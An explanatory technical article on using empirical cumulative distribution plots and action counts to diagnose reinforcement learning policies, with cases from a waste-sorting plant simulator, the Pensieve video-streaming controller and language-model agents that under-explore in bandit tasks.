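If a policy empties a slow container twice per episode, 15 test episodes give 30 emptyings. An *empirical cumulative distribution function*, or ECDF, shows all 30 in one curve. The horizontal axis is volume, and the curve's height at each volume is the share of emptyings at or below it. Pendyala and colleagues added this plot to their simulator in 2023 to find out which volumes a policy targets and how reliably it reaches them.

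### Building and reading the curve

Let $v_1,\dots,v_n$ be the volumes at which the policy emptied a container. The ECDF is

$$F_n(v)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[v_k\le v],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a container was emptied eight times, at 30.0, 20.1, 29.6, 30.2, 19.8, 30.0, 20.3 and 29.9 units. We build the cumulative distribution by sorting these values and adding 1/8 for each one.

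| Volume | Emptyings at or below it | Height of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 19.8 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 20.1 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 20.3 | 3 | 0.375 |
| 29.6 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 29.9 | 5 | 0.625 |
| 30.0 | 7 | 0.875 |
| 30.2 | 8 | 1 |

The curve is flat between these volumes, so it looks like a staircase. The step at 30.0 is twice the usual height because there were two emptyings at that volume. In general, the curve jumps by $i/n$ at a value shared by $i$ of the $n$ observations, according to the *ecdf* page in R Documentation, the manual for the statistics language R.

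The cumulative distribution rises steeply around 20 and again around 30, which seem to be the volumes the policy targets. Between them it stays flat at 0.375, because three of the eight emptyings were near 20 and the other five were near 30. The mean volume is 26.2, but the policy never emptied the container near that volume.

A steeper rise means that the policy is more consistent. How steep the curve looks also depends on the proportions of the plot, so it helps to measure the distance between the volumes where the curve passes 0.1 and 0.9. The middle 80 per cent of emptyings fall between these volumes. Even an excellent policy will show some spread. If a container gains 1.2 units per step and the policy empties it as soon as it holds at least 30, the volumes will spread between 30 and 31.2 even without noise. A policy can also consistently empty containers at the wrong volumes, so the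 plot should mark the optimal volumes with vertical dashed lines.

The curve's height at a limit is the share of emptyings at or below that limit, and 1 minus the height is the share above it. The University of Virginia Library's *Understanding Empirical Cumulative Distribution Functions* demonstrates how to read this kind of curve. Overflows don't appear in the curve, because an overflow ends the episode before the policy has emptied the container.

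A plateau is not always a bad sign, because a good policy may need more than one of a container's optimal volumes. For seven containers and one press, *Curriculum RL meets Monte Carlo Planning* reports a ratio of 45.7 between emptyings at the better volume and emptyings at the fallback for the policy with the fewest collisions. With the collision program, the ratio was 1.0. If every emptying lay near one of the two volumes, the plateau would be at about 0.02 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. The researchers attribute the extra early emptyings to predicted collisions. We couldn't tell from the plateau's height alone whether those emptyings were necessary.

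### The curves of policies A, B and C

Policy A's curve stays at 0 until a volume of 20, where it jumps to 1. Policy B's curve rises to 6/11, or about 0.55, at 25, stays flat, and rises to 1 at 30. Dashed lines at the two optima, 20 and 30, make both faults easy to see. Policy A empties only at the lower optimum, and more than half of Policy B's emptyings fall between the two.

Policy C's curve jumps from 0 to 1 at 30, as a perfect policy's would, because its blocked requests add no volumes to the data. Even if the data included the volumes at which it made those requests, the curve would still look almost vertical, because they range only from 29.5 to 29.9 and the axis runs to 40.

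The curve keeps only one action and one state variable from the occupancy measure and sums the counts over everything else, including the time left on the press.

### Which quantity to plot

The volume at the moment of emptying is the natural first choice in the plant, because the reward depends on it. We can also plot the waiting time between emptyings or the reward for each request. The constructed example gives these curves:

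| Policy | Volume at emptying | Waiting time | Reward per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | to 1 at 20 | to 1 at 200 steps | to 1 at 1/3 |
| B | to 6/11 at 25, to 1 at 30 | to 6/11 at 250 steps, to 1 at 300 | to 6/11 at 0, to 1 at 1 |
| C | to 1 at 30 | to 1 at 300 steps | to 5/6 at −0.1, to 1 at 1 |

Waiting times add nothing here because the material arrives at a constant rate, but with random inflow they can show what a policy responds to. Suppose the noise in each step has a standard deviation of 0.05 units. If a policy always empties at 30 units, its volume curve is vertical and its waiting times have a standard deviation of about 9 steps. If it empties every 300 steps, whatever the level, its waiting-time curve is vertical and its volumes have a standard deviation of about 0.9 units. The second pattern would suggest that the policy empties at regular intervals, perhaps set by another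 container. The first wait of each episode has to be left out because containers start partly full. The end of the episode cuts off the last wait, which makes long waits look rarer than they are.

Of the three curves, only the reward curve exposes Policy C, because five in six of its requests earn −0.1. It also puts containers with different optimal volumes on the same scale. Pendyala and colleagues plotted this curve in 2023 for a handwritten rule that empties the first container that is within one unit of its optimal volume. About 90 per cent of the rule's positive rewards were between 0.75 and 1, and the few negative ones came from requests made while no press was free.

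But the reward curve doesn't show the direction of a mistake. In the constructed example, emptying at 28 is too early and emptying at 32 is too late, yet both earn 0.61. An average reward shows even less. In *Curriculum RL meets Monte Carlo Planning*, the collision program raised the average reward per action from 0.4 to 0.7 with seven containers. Either better volumes or fewer blocked requests could produce such a rise.

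### Which actions to count

Each container needs its own curve. Suppose one container has its best volume at 20 and another at 30, and the policy always empties both at those volumes. A pooled curve would have two rises with a plateau between them, which would make the policy look inconsistent. Dividing each volume by the container's best volume fixes this, but containers that fill quickly would still dominate the curve. If one container takes 30 steps to fill and another takes 300, the slow one supplies only one in eleven emptyings. Even if the policy emptied the slow container too early every time, the pooled curve would shift by no more than 0.09. Pendyala and colleagues (2024) therefore drew a separate curve for each of eleven containers and included its fill rate.

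We have to leave out steps in which the policy does nothing. Policy C's slow container is emptied 10 times in 3,000 steps, so emptyings would make up only 0.3 per cent of the data if we included every step. The volume curve would be a nearly straight line from 0 to 30 units, which describes how the container fills up. Nearly all the rewards would be zero, so the reward curve would consist almost entirely of one jump there, which would also hide Policy B's bad emptyings.

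The ECDF doesn't show how often a policy acts, because every curve ends at 1. Policy A starts the press 15 times and Policy C only 10, so the plot should give the number of emptyings next to each curve. Alternatively, the vertical axis can show counts, an option available in the Python plotting library seaborn.

The share of steps in which a policy takes an action can mislead if the action wasn't always possible. *LocusRL* (2026) examines policies in a betting game with moves like those in poker, and calculates the raise rate from only the decisions where raising was allowed. Two policies, trained from different seeds, raised at all 68 of their opportunities. A third had 89 opportunities and never raised. Dividing by all decisions would give the first two a raise rate of 69 per cent, which would wrongly suggest a mixed strategy. For the plant, the matching denominator is the number of steps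 when a press was free and the container wasn't empty. Raising, calling and folding have no natural order, so an ECDF over them would be meaningless, and a table of counts is enough.

### ECDF or histogram?

A histogram sorts the volumes into bins and draws a bar for the number in each. Its shape depends on how the bins are chosen. With bins ten units wide, starting at zero, the eight emptyings from the first example give one between 10 and 20, four between 20 and 30, and three between 30 and 40. This looks like a single hump, even though no volumes fall near the middle of the tallest bin. With bins two units wide, the histogram shows two separate groups.

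A badly chosen bin size can also create apparent features out of chance, according to seaborn's *Visualizing distributions of data*. A badly chosen amount of smoothing can do the same to a density curve, which may also extend past natural limits. In the plant, the curve could suggest emptyings above the capacity of 40 units. The ECDF plots every volume without binning or smoothing. It also makes policies easier to compare, because three staircases can share a panel, while three sets of overlapping bars can be hard to tell apart.

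The disadvantage of an ECDF is that peaks are harder to see. Two habits form two humps in a histogram, but in an ECDF they appear only as changes in slope. A small group of unusual emptyings may produce only a slight kink. *Visualizing distributions*, a textbook chapter on these plots, describes them as less intuitive than histograms and seldom used outside highly technical publications. Plant operators may well prefer a histogram, which is worth drawing with several bin widths, as the book's chapter on histograms, also titled *Visualizing distributions*, advises.

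### Performance profiles

Researchers also use cumulative curves to compare learning algorithms, and these are easy to confuse with the curves above. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommended them because most papers compared algorithms by an average over a few training runs, often between three and ten per task. If we train an algorithm $N$ times on each of $M$ tasks, we get $MN$ scores $x_{m,n}$. To make the tasks comparable, we rescale the scores. In Atari video games, for example, 0 usually stands for random play and 1 for an average human. The *performance profile* is the share of runs that score above a threshold $\tau$:

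$$\hat F(\tau)=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[x_{m,n}>\tau].$$

*Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022), which adopted the method, describes these profiles as a form of ECDF with confidence bands. Unlike a standard ECDF, a profile falls from 1 to 0, and a higher curve is better. One algorithm *stochastically dominates* another if its curve is never below the other's and is above it somewhere. Agarwal and colleagues note that this is rare when there are many tasks. On Atari games, the profiles of IQN and Rainbow, two relatives of DQN, crossed at about twice the human score. IQN had more runs above that level, but Rainbow did better at lower thresholds.

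"Higher is better" doesn't apply to emptying volumes, because volumes above and below the target are both worse. More fundamentally, each observation in a profile is the score of a whole training run, while each observation in an action curve is a single action. If three algorithms always produced Policies A, B and C respectively, their profiles would be identical, each dropping from 1 to 0 at a score of 5.0.

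Mixing policies from different seeds in one action curve can also produce a misleading plateau. If half of the policies aim at 20 and half at 30, the curve is flat between those values even though no single policy aims at both. Scores can split in the same way. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports on 1,000 DQN policies for a task in which a car has to climb a hill. Most scored about −450 and some about −250, so the mean of −425 described neither group.

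The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still recommends performance profiles. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports the worst run and the share of runs that reach a score of 0.9, which is one point on a profile. *SafeExplorer* (2026) compares six methods for controlling simulated robots, using both reward and the number of falls. Counting falls brings the comparison closer to diagnosing mistakes.

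For both measures, it plots the *interquartile mean*, the average of the middle half of the runs. This average is stable with few runs, but it leaves out the worst quarter. That is a concern because *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* reports that DQN had rare catastrophic failures in nearly every environment tested. In a full profile, such runs still appear as a small drop at the low end.

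## How can one tell that a policy acts too early?

If a policy systematically empties too early, its ECDF rises steeply to the left of the best optimal volume. Emptying early can also be good planning when the press will soon be busy, so we need a test in which a press is always free. The 2023 plant study includes such a test, and its comparison of time steps shows how easily a policy learns to empty too early.

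### The 2023 experiments

Pendyala and colleagues trained PPO, TRPO and DQN on eight versions of the plant, which had 5 or 11 containers, either two presses or one for each container, and time steps of 60 or 120 seconds. For each algorithm and version, they trained 15 policies from different seeds, 360 in all. Training lasted two million steps with 5 containers and five million with 11. They then ran the best and the median policy of each set for 15 test episodes. The table gives the mean accumulated reward, with the best policy first and the median second.

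| Containers | Presses | Time step | PPO | TRPO | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 60 s | 38.55 / 29.94 | 37.35 / 4.93 | 29.50 / 1.57 |
| 5 | 2 | 120 s | 51.43 / 49.81 | 38.33 / 16.86 | 42.96 / 7.90 |
| 5 | 5 | 60 s | 37.54 / 30.64 | 33.62 / 7.36 | 23.98 / 1.96 |
| 5 | 5 | 120 s | 50.42 / 47.23 | 47.36 / 5.39 | 43.26 / 8.56 |
| 11 | 2 | 60 s | 31.01 / 23.25 | 26.62 / 4.26 | 42.63 / 11.84 |
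| 11 | 2 | 120 s | 54.30 / 49.58 | 45.78 / 32.08 | 72.19 / 24.07 |
| 11 | 11 | 60 s | 27.87 / 17.57 | 15.66 / 4.90 | 28.32 / 8.49 |
| 11 | 11 | 120 s | 47.75 / 42.37 | 50.55 / 34.29 | 29.06 / 13.16 |

The best score was higher with the longer step in all twelve comparisons. With 5 containers and two presses, PPO's best score rose from 38.55 to 51.43. The standard deviations across episodes were 1.87 and 3.00, so the difference of almost 13 has a standard error of about 0.9. Luck in the test episodes can't explain a difference that large.

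The ECDFs show that the PPO policy trained with 60-second steps lost reward by emptying the two slowest-filling containers, C1-60 and C1-70, well before they reached their best volumes. (The 60 in C1-60 is unrelated to the time step.) More than 90 per cent of its emptyings of C1-60 were within about 3 units of that container's third-best optimal volume. For C1-70, more than 90 per cent were within about 5 units of the third-best optimum. The policy trained with 120-second steps emptied both containers closer to their best volumes.

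Longer steps did not have this effect on every algorithm. With them, DQN emptied C1-60 further from the best volume, and more than half of those emptyings were within 3 units of the second-best. Its total still rose from 29.50 to 42.96 because it emptied three other containers at better volumes, so the total alone would not show that C1-60 had got worse. TRPO's behaviour on individual containers hardly changed, and neither did its best score.

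### Was it the training or the test?

The researchers tested every policy with 120-second steps, including those trained with 60-second steps. This puts all the scores on the same scale, but for the policies trained with shorter steps, twice as much happens in the plant between decisions as in training. The gain from 38.55 to 51.43 may therefore arise both because learning is harder with short steps and because the change of step length hurts the policy in the test.

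The change of step length probably didn't cause the early emptying, though. If a policy empties a container as soon as its level passes a certain volume, longer steps let the level rise further between decisions, so the policy tends to overshoot and empty the container later. If the policy empties with a fixed probability at each decision, it gets half as many chances on the way up, which also delays the emptying. Either way, longer steps would shift the ECDF to the right, but the curves for the slow containers were too far to the left.

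A later experiment in *Curriculum RL meets Monte Carlo Planning*, which used 60-second steps throughout, supports this. With 7 to 11 containers and one press, plain PPO's ratio of emptyings at the better volume to emptyings at the fallback was 0.0 for both the best and the median policy.

The policies also trained for different amounts of plant time, since two million steps cover about 3.8 years at 60 seconds each and 7.6 years at 120 seconds. Isolating the effect of step length would require training each policy for the same amount of plant time, then testing it over the same 20 hours with the step length it trained on.

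Farrahi and Mahmood (2023), in *Reducing the Cost of Cycle-Time Tuning for Real-World Policy Optimization*, ran a cleaner comparison on a simulated robot arm. Their simulator always advanced in steps of 2 milliseconds, and each policy held its chosen action for between 4 and 64 milliseconds during both training and measurement. PPO with its standard settings learned almost nothing at 4 milliseconds, and it learned more slowly at the longest intervals than at intermediate ones. Tuning the amount of data per update separately for each interval improved the results substantially.

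### A press for every container

With as many presses as containers, an early emptying can't be good planning, so every rise at a lower optimum is plainly a mistake.

The extra presses did not raise PPO's best scores. With 120-second steps, going from two presses to five changed the score from 51.43 to 50.42, and going from two to eleven changed it from 54.30 to 47.75. If most of the lost reward had come from competition for the presses, the scores should have gone up. However, the state contains a timer for each press, so a policy with eleven presses has nine more inputs to learn to use, which may have lowered its score. The test also uses newly trained policies, so it shows a weakness of the algorithm but doesn't prove that a particular policy for the two-press plant empties too early. Pendyala and colleagues found no policy in that plant that anticipated a shortage of presses, so good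 planning is an unlikely explanation for early emptying there too.

For the plant with eleven containers and eleven presses, the researchers plotted the ECDF of the reward per emptying action. PPO's curve showed a large share of negative rewards, which they traced to emptying slow containers too early. All 15 of DQN's test episodes instead ended in an overflow, which is easy to overlook in the curve. Reaching a total reward of 29 despite the overflow requires at least 30 emptyings, so the single reward of −1 for the overflow accounts for only about 3 per cent of the curve's height. It helps to print the number of overflows next to the plot.

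The share of steps in which a policy tries to empty something gives a quicker check. In the same plant, PPO did so in more than 30 per cent of steps, while the handwritten rule that waits until a container is within one unit of its best volume did so in 17.4 per cent. Over a full episode of 600 steps, that is more than 180 attempts against about 104. Because the same amount of material arrives on average whatever the policy does, we can estimate the average load:

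$$\text{average emptying volume}\approx\frac{\text{material that arrives}}{\text{number of emptyings}}.$$

If nearly all the attempts succeeded, PPO's average load was at most about 58 per cent of the rule's. This check needs only a count. It fails when a policy empties some containers too early and others too late, because the errors cancel in the average.

### Why learning algorithms favour acting early

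One reason is that learning algorithms discount late rewards, while the test gives all rewards equal weight. In the 2023 study, the researchers used the software library Stable-Baselines3 and kept its defaults for every setting they didn't list. The library's *Source code for stable_baselines3.ppo.ppo* gives a default discount factor of 0.99 per step, however long the step is.

We can see the effect in the constructed example. The slow container gains 0.1 units a minute, and emptying it earns 1/3 at a volume of 20 and 1 at a volume of 30. If a policy starts with an empty container and empties it every $k$ steps for a reward of $h$, the discounted sum is

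$$h\gamma^{k}+h\gamma^{2k}+\dots=\frac{h\gamma^{k}}{1-\gamma^{k}}.$$

| Habit | Discounted sum, 60 s steps | Discounted sum, 120 s steps | Undiscounted total in 50 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty at 20 | 0.052 | 0.192 | 5 |
| Empty at 30 | 0.052 | 0.284 | 10 |

With 60-second steps, emptying at 20 and waiting have the same discounted return, although waiting doubles the test score. If the container filled a little more slowly, emptying at 20 would have the higher return. With 120-second steps, the return from waiting is about 50% higher than from emptying at 20. A policy that acts too early may therefore have learned the behavior that its discount factor favors. Whether this was true of C1-60 depends on its fill rate and on the reward for emptying at each of its optimal volumes.

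Bringing the discount factor closer to 1, the obvious remedy, made performance worse on one task. Farrahi and Mahmood tried this for short steps, adjusting the discount factor and a related setting so that rewards lost weight at the same rate per second as before. They suspect that the learning signal became noisier because each estimate then depended on more steps.

Even if the objective favours waiting, the algorithm has to try waiting before it can learn that this brings more reward. Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020), in *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration*, point out that when a program explores by choosing a random action at each step, the probability of acting consistently falls exponentially with the number of steps. In the plant with five containers, a policy that picks each of its six actions equally often leaves a given container alone for 100 steps with a probability of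 $(5/6)^{100}$, or about one in 83 million. With 60-second steps, a container takes that long to fill from 20 to 30 units. With 120-second steps, the same wait takes 50 steps, and the probability is about one in 9,000. Training episodes in the 2023 study started with random volumes of up to 30 units, so the algorithms encountered some fairly full containers, but after a container was first emptied, they had to wait for it to fill from zero.

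Blocking impossible actions makes waiting somewhat easier to discover. When Maus and colleagues blocked them during training in their newer simulator, PPO's total rewards went from negative to positive, although they trained each policy from only one seed. Blocking them forces the policy to wait while the presses are busy, but it doesn't stop the policy from emptying too early when a press is free.

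A container also reaches its lower optima first as it fills. A policy that has learned to empty at 20 earns 1/3 each time. If it waits slightly longer, it earns less, and at 25 it earns nothing. Only a much longer wait earns more, but PPO changes its policy in small steps. Dabney and colleagues describe the same difficulty for random exploration, which rarely strays far enough from the current policy to leave such a local optimum. They suggest repeating a randomly chosen action for a random number of steps.

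Mistakes with fast-filling containers can keep slow-filling ones from reaching their best volume. Pendyala and colleagues (2024) found that most of plain PPO's training episodes ended early because a container exceeded its volume limit. If an overflow ends an episode after 100 steps, a container that takes 300 steps to fill can't reach its best volume unless it started nearly full.

Short steps create a further problem for algorithms such as DQN, which estimate the value of each action. The important choice is often between emptying a container now and emptying it one step later, and the shorter the step, the smaller the difference in value. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) reported that such methods fail with small time steps, both in theory and in experiments. Blanchet, Hao and Xu (2026), in *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions*,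 showed that the problem can sometimes be avoided. For a class of systems with smooth random motion, they proved a limit on the reward lost during learning that doesn't grow as the steps get shorter. Their algorithm first learns a model of the system, and the proof relies on conditions that a plant may not meet if its containers are emptied suddenly.

*Control Frequency Adaptation via Action Persistence in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that shorter steps allow a wider range of policies, possibly including better ones, but make learning harder. A plant that switches to longer steps to prevent early emptying loses some precision, particularly for containers that fill quickly.

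### Teaching a policy to wait

In a 2024 study, Pendyala and colleagues trained PPO in five stages for a plant with eleven containers and two presses, starting with an easier task in which useful actions were common.

| Stage | Training steps | Time step | Episode length | What the policy trains on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 million | 30 s | 25 steps | Steady filling, no shortage of presses, extra rewards for containers on their way to the best volume |
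| 2 | 1 million | 30 s | 25 steps | The same plant, with a reward for precise emptying |
| 3 | 1 million | 30 s | 25 steps | A small penalty for every emptying |
| 4 | 0.5 million | 60 s | up to 600 steps | Random filling and two presses; only the network that predicts future rewards learns |
| 5 | 0.5 million | 60 s | up to 600 steps | The same plant; the policy learns again, but only in small changes |

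The researchers chose the starting volumes in the first stage so that at least 8 to 11 emptyings in each 25-step episode would be worthwhile. In the full plant, the finished policy emptied containers only 56 times in up to 600 steps. The short episodes also kept rewards close to the decisions that led to them, since a reward 25 steps away keeps 78 per cent of its weight. These early stages used even shorter time steps than the 2023 experiments, which suggests that a short step isn't a problem in itself. The number of steps between a decision and its reward matters more.

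Plain PPO and the researchers' handwritten controller each made 62 emptyings. The average deviation from the ideal volume, apparently in per cent, was 3.55 for the staged policy, 4.47 for the handwritten controller and 15.16 for plain PPO. The staged policy also used the presses 12 per cent less than the handwritten controller and 24 per cent less than plain PPO.

The ECDFs show plain PPO's poor timing, which could not be seen from the number of emptyings alone. Plain PPO's curves were widely spread, especially for four slow-filling containers, and some of its emptyings were dangerously late. The staged policy's curves were steep for every container.

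These figures come from each method's best training run. Without testing the stages separately, we can't tell which change led the policy to wait.

*Curriculum RL meets Monte Carlo Planning* addressed the small early rewards more directly. In the first of its three training phases, the policy earned a reward only for emptying a container at the better volume, so it had no lower optimum to settle at. Emptying at the lower optimum became worthwhile in the second phase. With 7 to 11 containers, the best and median policies trained this way made 18 to 21 emptyings per container, compared with 30 to 35 for plain PPO.

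*Let it Cook* (Watson, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach by letting a policy commit, as a single action, to waiting for a set number of steps, such as 5 or 15, without observing anything in the meantime. A long wait then takes only a few decisions, so random exploration is much more likely to try it. The algorithm favors longer waits only among actions that it estimates to be about equally good for the task. In simulated cooking, coffee-making and control tasks, some policies waited for more than half the time without doing the task worse.

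Watson and colleagues can also add waiting to an existing policy by training a second policy that chooses between following the first and doing nothing. In the sorting plant, this second policy could postpone emptyings that come too early. But once it starts a wait, it can't react until the wait ends, and one of the eleven containers may approach its capacity in that time. The longest permitted wait would therefore have to be short enough for the container that fills fastest.

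## How can one tell that a policy acts in the wrong amounts or never uses some of its actions?

A policy that waits before emptying a container can still, like Policy B, empty it at a volume that doesn't make a whole number of products. The 2023 simulator by Pendyala and colleagues leaves out the costly return of the surplus. The leftover material disappears, and only the reward reflects its cost. A trajectory plot therefore never shows material coming back, so we have to calculate the surplus from the emptying volumes.

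### Plotting what is left over

In an ECDF of emptying volumes, wrong amounts appear as a rise between the optimal volumes, such as Policy B's rise at 25. A gradual rise is harder to judge. Knowing that most of PPO's emptyings of container C1-70 were within about 5 units of an optimum, for example, doesn't tell us how many of them left material over. A more direct test is to plot the remainder after dividing each volume $v$ by the product size $b$:

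$$\rho=v-b\lfloor v/b\rfloor.$$

With a product size of 10, Policy A's remainders are all 0, so its loads make whole products even though it empties too early. Five of Policy B's remainders are 0 and six are 5, which suggests that it wrongly targets 25. If a policy ignored the product size, its remainders would spread evenly, and their ECDF would be close to a straight line from 0 to 10. We still need the ordinary volume curve, because a load of 10 also has a remainder of 0 even though 10 is not an optimal volume for the container.

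Remainders can be misleading for loads just short of a multiple. The eight emptyings in the earlier ECDF example included 19.8, 29.6 and 29.9 units. Their remainders of 9.8, 9.6 and 9.9 look like the worst possible misses, yet each load was within half a unit of a multiple. It is better to plot the distance to the nearest multiple, with a minus sign for loads that fall short.

The plain remainder is the right measure of waste. By the simulator's formula, a load of 29.9 makes only two products. The eight loads make 18 products and leave 29.9 units over. Adding 0.4 units to each of the three short loads would have raised the output to 21. The reward barely reflects this loss. With the bell curve of the constructed example, emptying at 29.9 earns 0.999, because the curve gives the same reward for a small shortfall as for an equally small excess. Real bales are less exact than the formula, so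 an operator would want measurements from the plant before making a policy aim slightly high.

As a remedy, the Bochum group's *Curriculum RL meets Monte Carlo Planning* rewarded only precise emptying in the last training phase, giving a policy a reward of 1 for emptying within one unit of either optimal volume. The best policies then missed the nearest optimum by 6.5 to 8.0 per cent on average with 7 to 11 containers, and by 11.8 per cent with 12. In the group's 2024 study, plain PPO missed by more than 20 per cent on five of eleven containers, although Pendyala and colleagues had trained it only to empty at good volumes. These averages don't distinguish early emptying from leftover material, but the remainder plot would.

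If a policy never emptied one of the containers in this plant, that container would soon overflow, so a neglected action is easy to notice. In other tasks, each omission does little damage, so the neglect can go unnoticed for longer.

### Pensieve's missing bitrates

In 2017, researchers at MIT presented Pensieve, a learned controller for video streaming. A video player downloads a film in chunks of about four seconds and must choose a picture quality for each one. According to *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (2026), Pensieve takes 25 input numbers, including recent download speeds and the amount of video in the player's buffer, and picks one of six bitrates: 300, 750, 1200, 1850, 2850 or 4300 kilobits per second (kbps). The aim is a high bitrate with few interruptions and few jumps in quality.

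Dethise, Canini and Kandula (2019), in *Cracking Open the Black Box*, systematically varied the inputs of Pensieve, a learned streaming controller, and found anomalous behaviour. For example, it rarely chose 1200 or 2850 kbps. Meng, Wang and colleagues (2020) also observed this and investigated it further in *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems*. They had built Metis, a tool that translates a neural network into a decision tree, a set of if-then rules that people can read. Their test data were 455 recordings of real connections, 250 of them from mobile networks.

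A rarely used action isn't necessarily a mistake. If every connection is slow, a good policy will never pick 4300 kbps. Meng and colleagues argued that network conditions could explain a missing top or bottom bitrate, but not missing ones in the middle. Connection speeds might still happen to skip the middle values, so they also ran Pensieve on simulated links with constant speeds between 300 and 4500 kbps. Pensieve avoided the missing bitrates even on links that suited them exactly.

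The clearest case was a steady link of 3000 kbps, which carries about 2850 kbps of video. The best policy is to choose 2850 every time. Pensieve chose it in 0.4 per cent of its choices, a single chunk in a test video of 1,000 seconds, and divided the rest between 1850 and 4300.

Pensieve kept switching between 4300 and 1850 kbps because it could not sustain the higher bitrate, and the lower one left capacity unused. On this link, a four-second chunk at 4300 kbps takes about 6.0 seconds to download, so the buffer loses two seconds of video. A chunk at 1850 takes 2.6 seconds, so the buffer gains 1.4. If Pensieve picked 4300 for 41 per cent of chunks and 1850 for the rest, its average bitrate would be 2850, the same as the best policy's, even though viewers would see the quality jump back and forth.

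An ECDF of the chosen bitrates would show two jumps, at 1850 and 4300, and none at 2850. The curve is meaningful because bitrates have a natural order, but a missing jump is easy to overlook. A bar chart that includes every available action, even those never chosen, makes the gap obvious. The link with a constant speed, like the plant with a press for every container, then creates a situation in which we know the right action.

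Pensieve also avoided the bitrate that fit a 1300 kbps link, and its score for viewing quality there was 0.983. A handwritten rule based on the buffer level scored 1.050, but two other handwritten controllers scored only 0.904 and 0.803. Pensieve's missing action was a real fault, but choosing the obvious bitrate did not guarantee a higher score. On the 3000 kbps link, one controller settled on 2850 kbps so early that it had too little video buffered when a larger chunk arrived, and playback stalled.

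### Why training can drop an action

Meng and colleagues suggested that training caused the problem. Pensieve's type of learning algorithm makes an action more likely after it has led to a good reward. If four of the six bitrates already give fairly good results, the algorithm keeps reinforcing those four until the policy stops using the others and is stuck at a local optimum.

They also suggested that Pensieve may have met few conditions like the 3000 kbps link in training, since it gave no bitrate a high probability there. This might account for the swings on a perfectly steady link, but it fits less well with how rarely Pensieve chose the two bitrates on recordings of ordinary connections. Meng and colleagues did not retrain Pensieve to test either explanation.

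A simpler experiment shows how the first mechanism can work. *Examining Policy Entropy of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Personalization Tasks* (Dereventsov, Starnes and Webster, 2022) treats handwritten digit recognition as a decision task. The policy sees an image, picks one of ten labels, and earns a reward of 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. The paper compares a policy-gradient method, the family that includes PPO and Pensieve's algorithm, with Q-learning, the family that includes DQN. Both solved the task in about the same time and had similar reward curves, but for most of training the policy-gradient version never predicted the labels 2, 7 or 8.

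The reason lies in the update rule. The policy computes a score $z_k$ for each label $k$ and turns the scores into probabilities. After it has guessed label $a$ for image $s$ and received reward $r$, the score of label $k$ for any image $x$ becomes

$$z_k'(x)=z_k(x)+\lambda\, r\,\bigl(\mathbf{1}[a=k]-\pi(k\mid s)\bigr)\,\langle s,x\rangle .$$

Here $\lambda$ is the learning rate, $\pi(k\mid s)$ is the probability of label $k$, and $\langle s,x\rangle$ measures how much the two images overlap. The overlap is never negative because pixel values are never negative. A correct guess therefore raises the guessed label's score for all overlapping images and lowers the scores of the other nine labels. A wrong guess changes nothing, since $r$ is 0. If the policy seldom guesses a label, that label's score seldom rises, and it falls a little whenever the policy correctly guesses another label.

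Q-learning changes only the score of the label it has just guessed, moving it towards the reward received. Dereventsov and colleagues found the same tendency with standard versions of PPO and DQN. Their small example leaves out the bonus for trying varied actions that designers often add to counter the problem. Its decisions also have no later consequences, so the example makes the explanation for Pensieve plausible but doesn't prove it.

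Meng and colleagues repaired the policy without retraining it. Changing the reward and training again would have taken hours or days and might not have worked, whereas converting the network into a decision tree took less than 40 seconds. The tree learns from recorded examples of Pensieve's decisions, so they duplicated the examples with the bitrates it rarely chose until these made up about 1 per cent of the data. The resulting tree scored about 1 per cent higher than the original network on average. On the mobile recordings, the gain was 4 per cent at the 75th percentile. The method couldn't restore an action that a policy never takes, because there would be no examples to duplicate.

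Large video services value gains of even 1 per cent. *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that when Facebook tried a learned controller on more than 30 million viewing sessions, it raised the average bitrate by 1.6 per cent and reduced stalls by 0.4 per cent, which the company's researchers considered substantial.

*Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (2026) has since reported a fault in Pensieve that a count of its actions would miss. On very slow connections, Pensieve chose 465.6 kbps on average, while a reference policy chose 304.2 kbps. Pensieve could reach that average by choosing 750 kbps for 37 per cent of chunks and 300 kbps for the rest. Both are ordinary choices, so a bar chart over all connections would show nothing odd. The fault is a wrong amount rather than a missing action, and it appears only if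 we draw a separate chart for slow connections.

### Language models that stop trying new actions

A language model can also serve as a policy by reading a description of the state and writing an action. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested the 2-, 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2 on a multi-armed bandit task. The model has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can from a row of buttons, each with its own unknown average reward. Before each press, it reads the list of its earlier presses and their rewards. It can learn about a button's average reward only by pressing it, so a button it neglects may be the best one.

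The researchers measured *action coverage*, the share of available buttons that the model has pressed at least once. With ten buttons, the smallest model covered 40 per cent on average over 64 games, and the two larger ones covered 65 per cent. When the models did not write out their reasoning before each choice, all three covered about 25 per cent. With 20 buttons, even the largest models reached 45 per cent. Coverage hardly grew after the first ten presses, because the models kept returning to the best button they had found so far.

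In a second test, Schmied and colleagues wrote the history of button presses themselves, starting with random presses and then repeating the last one up to 100 times. The repeated button had only a one-in-ten chance of being the best. The smallest model chose the most frequent button 96 per cent of the time. The largest did so 14 per cent of the time, but it still favoured the best button it had already tried.

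A lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain this. The researchers asked the largest model to apply a standard formula that gives extra credit to buttons with few presses. It calculated the right button in 87 per cent of cases. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21 per cent of the time, and 58 per cent of the time it pressed the best button it had already tried. Someone who read only the calculations would have expected much better play, so the actions need to be counted separately.

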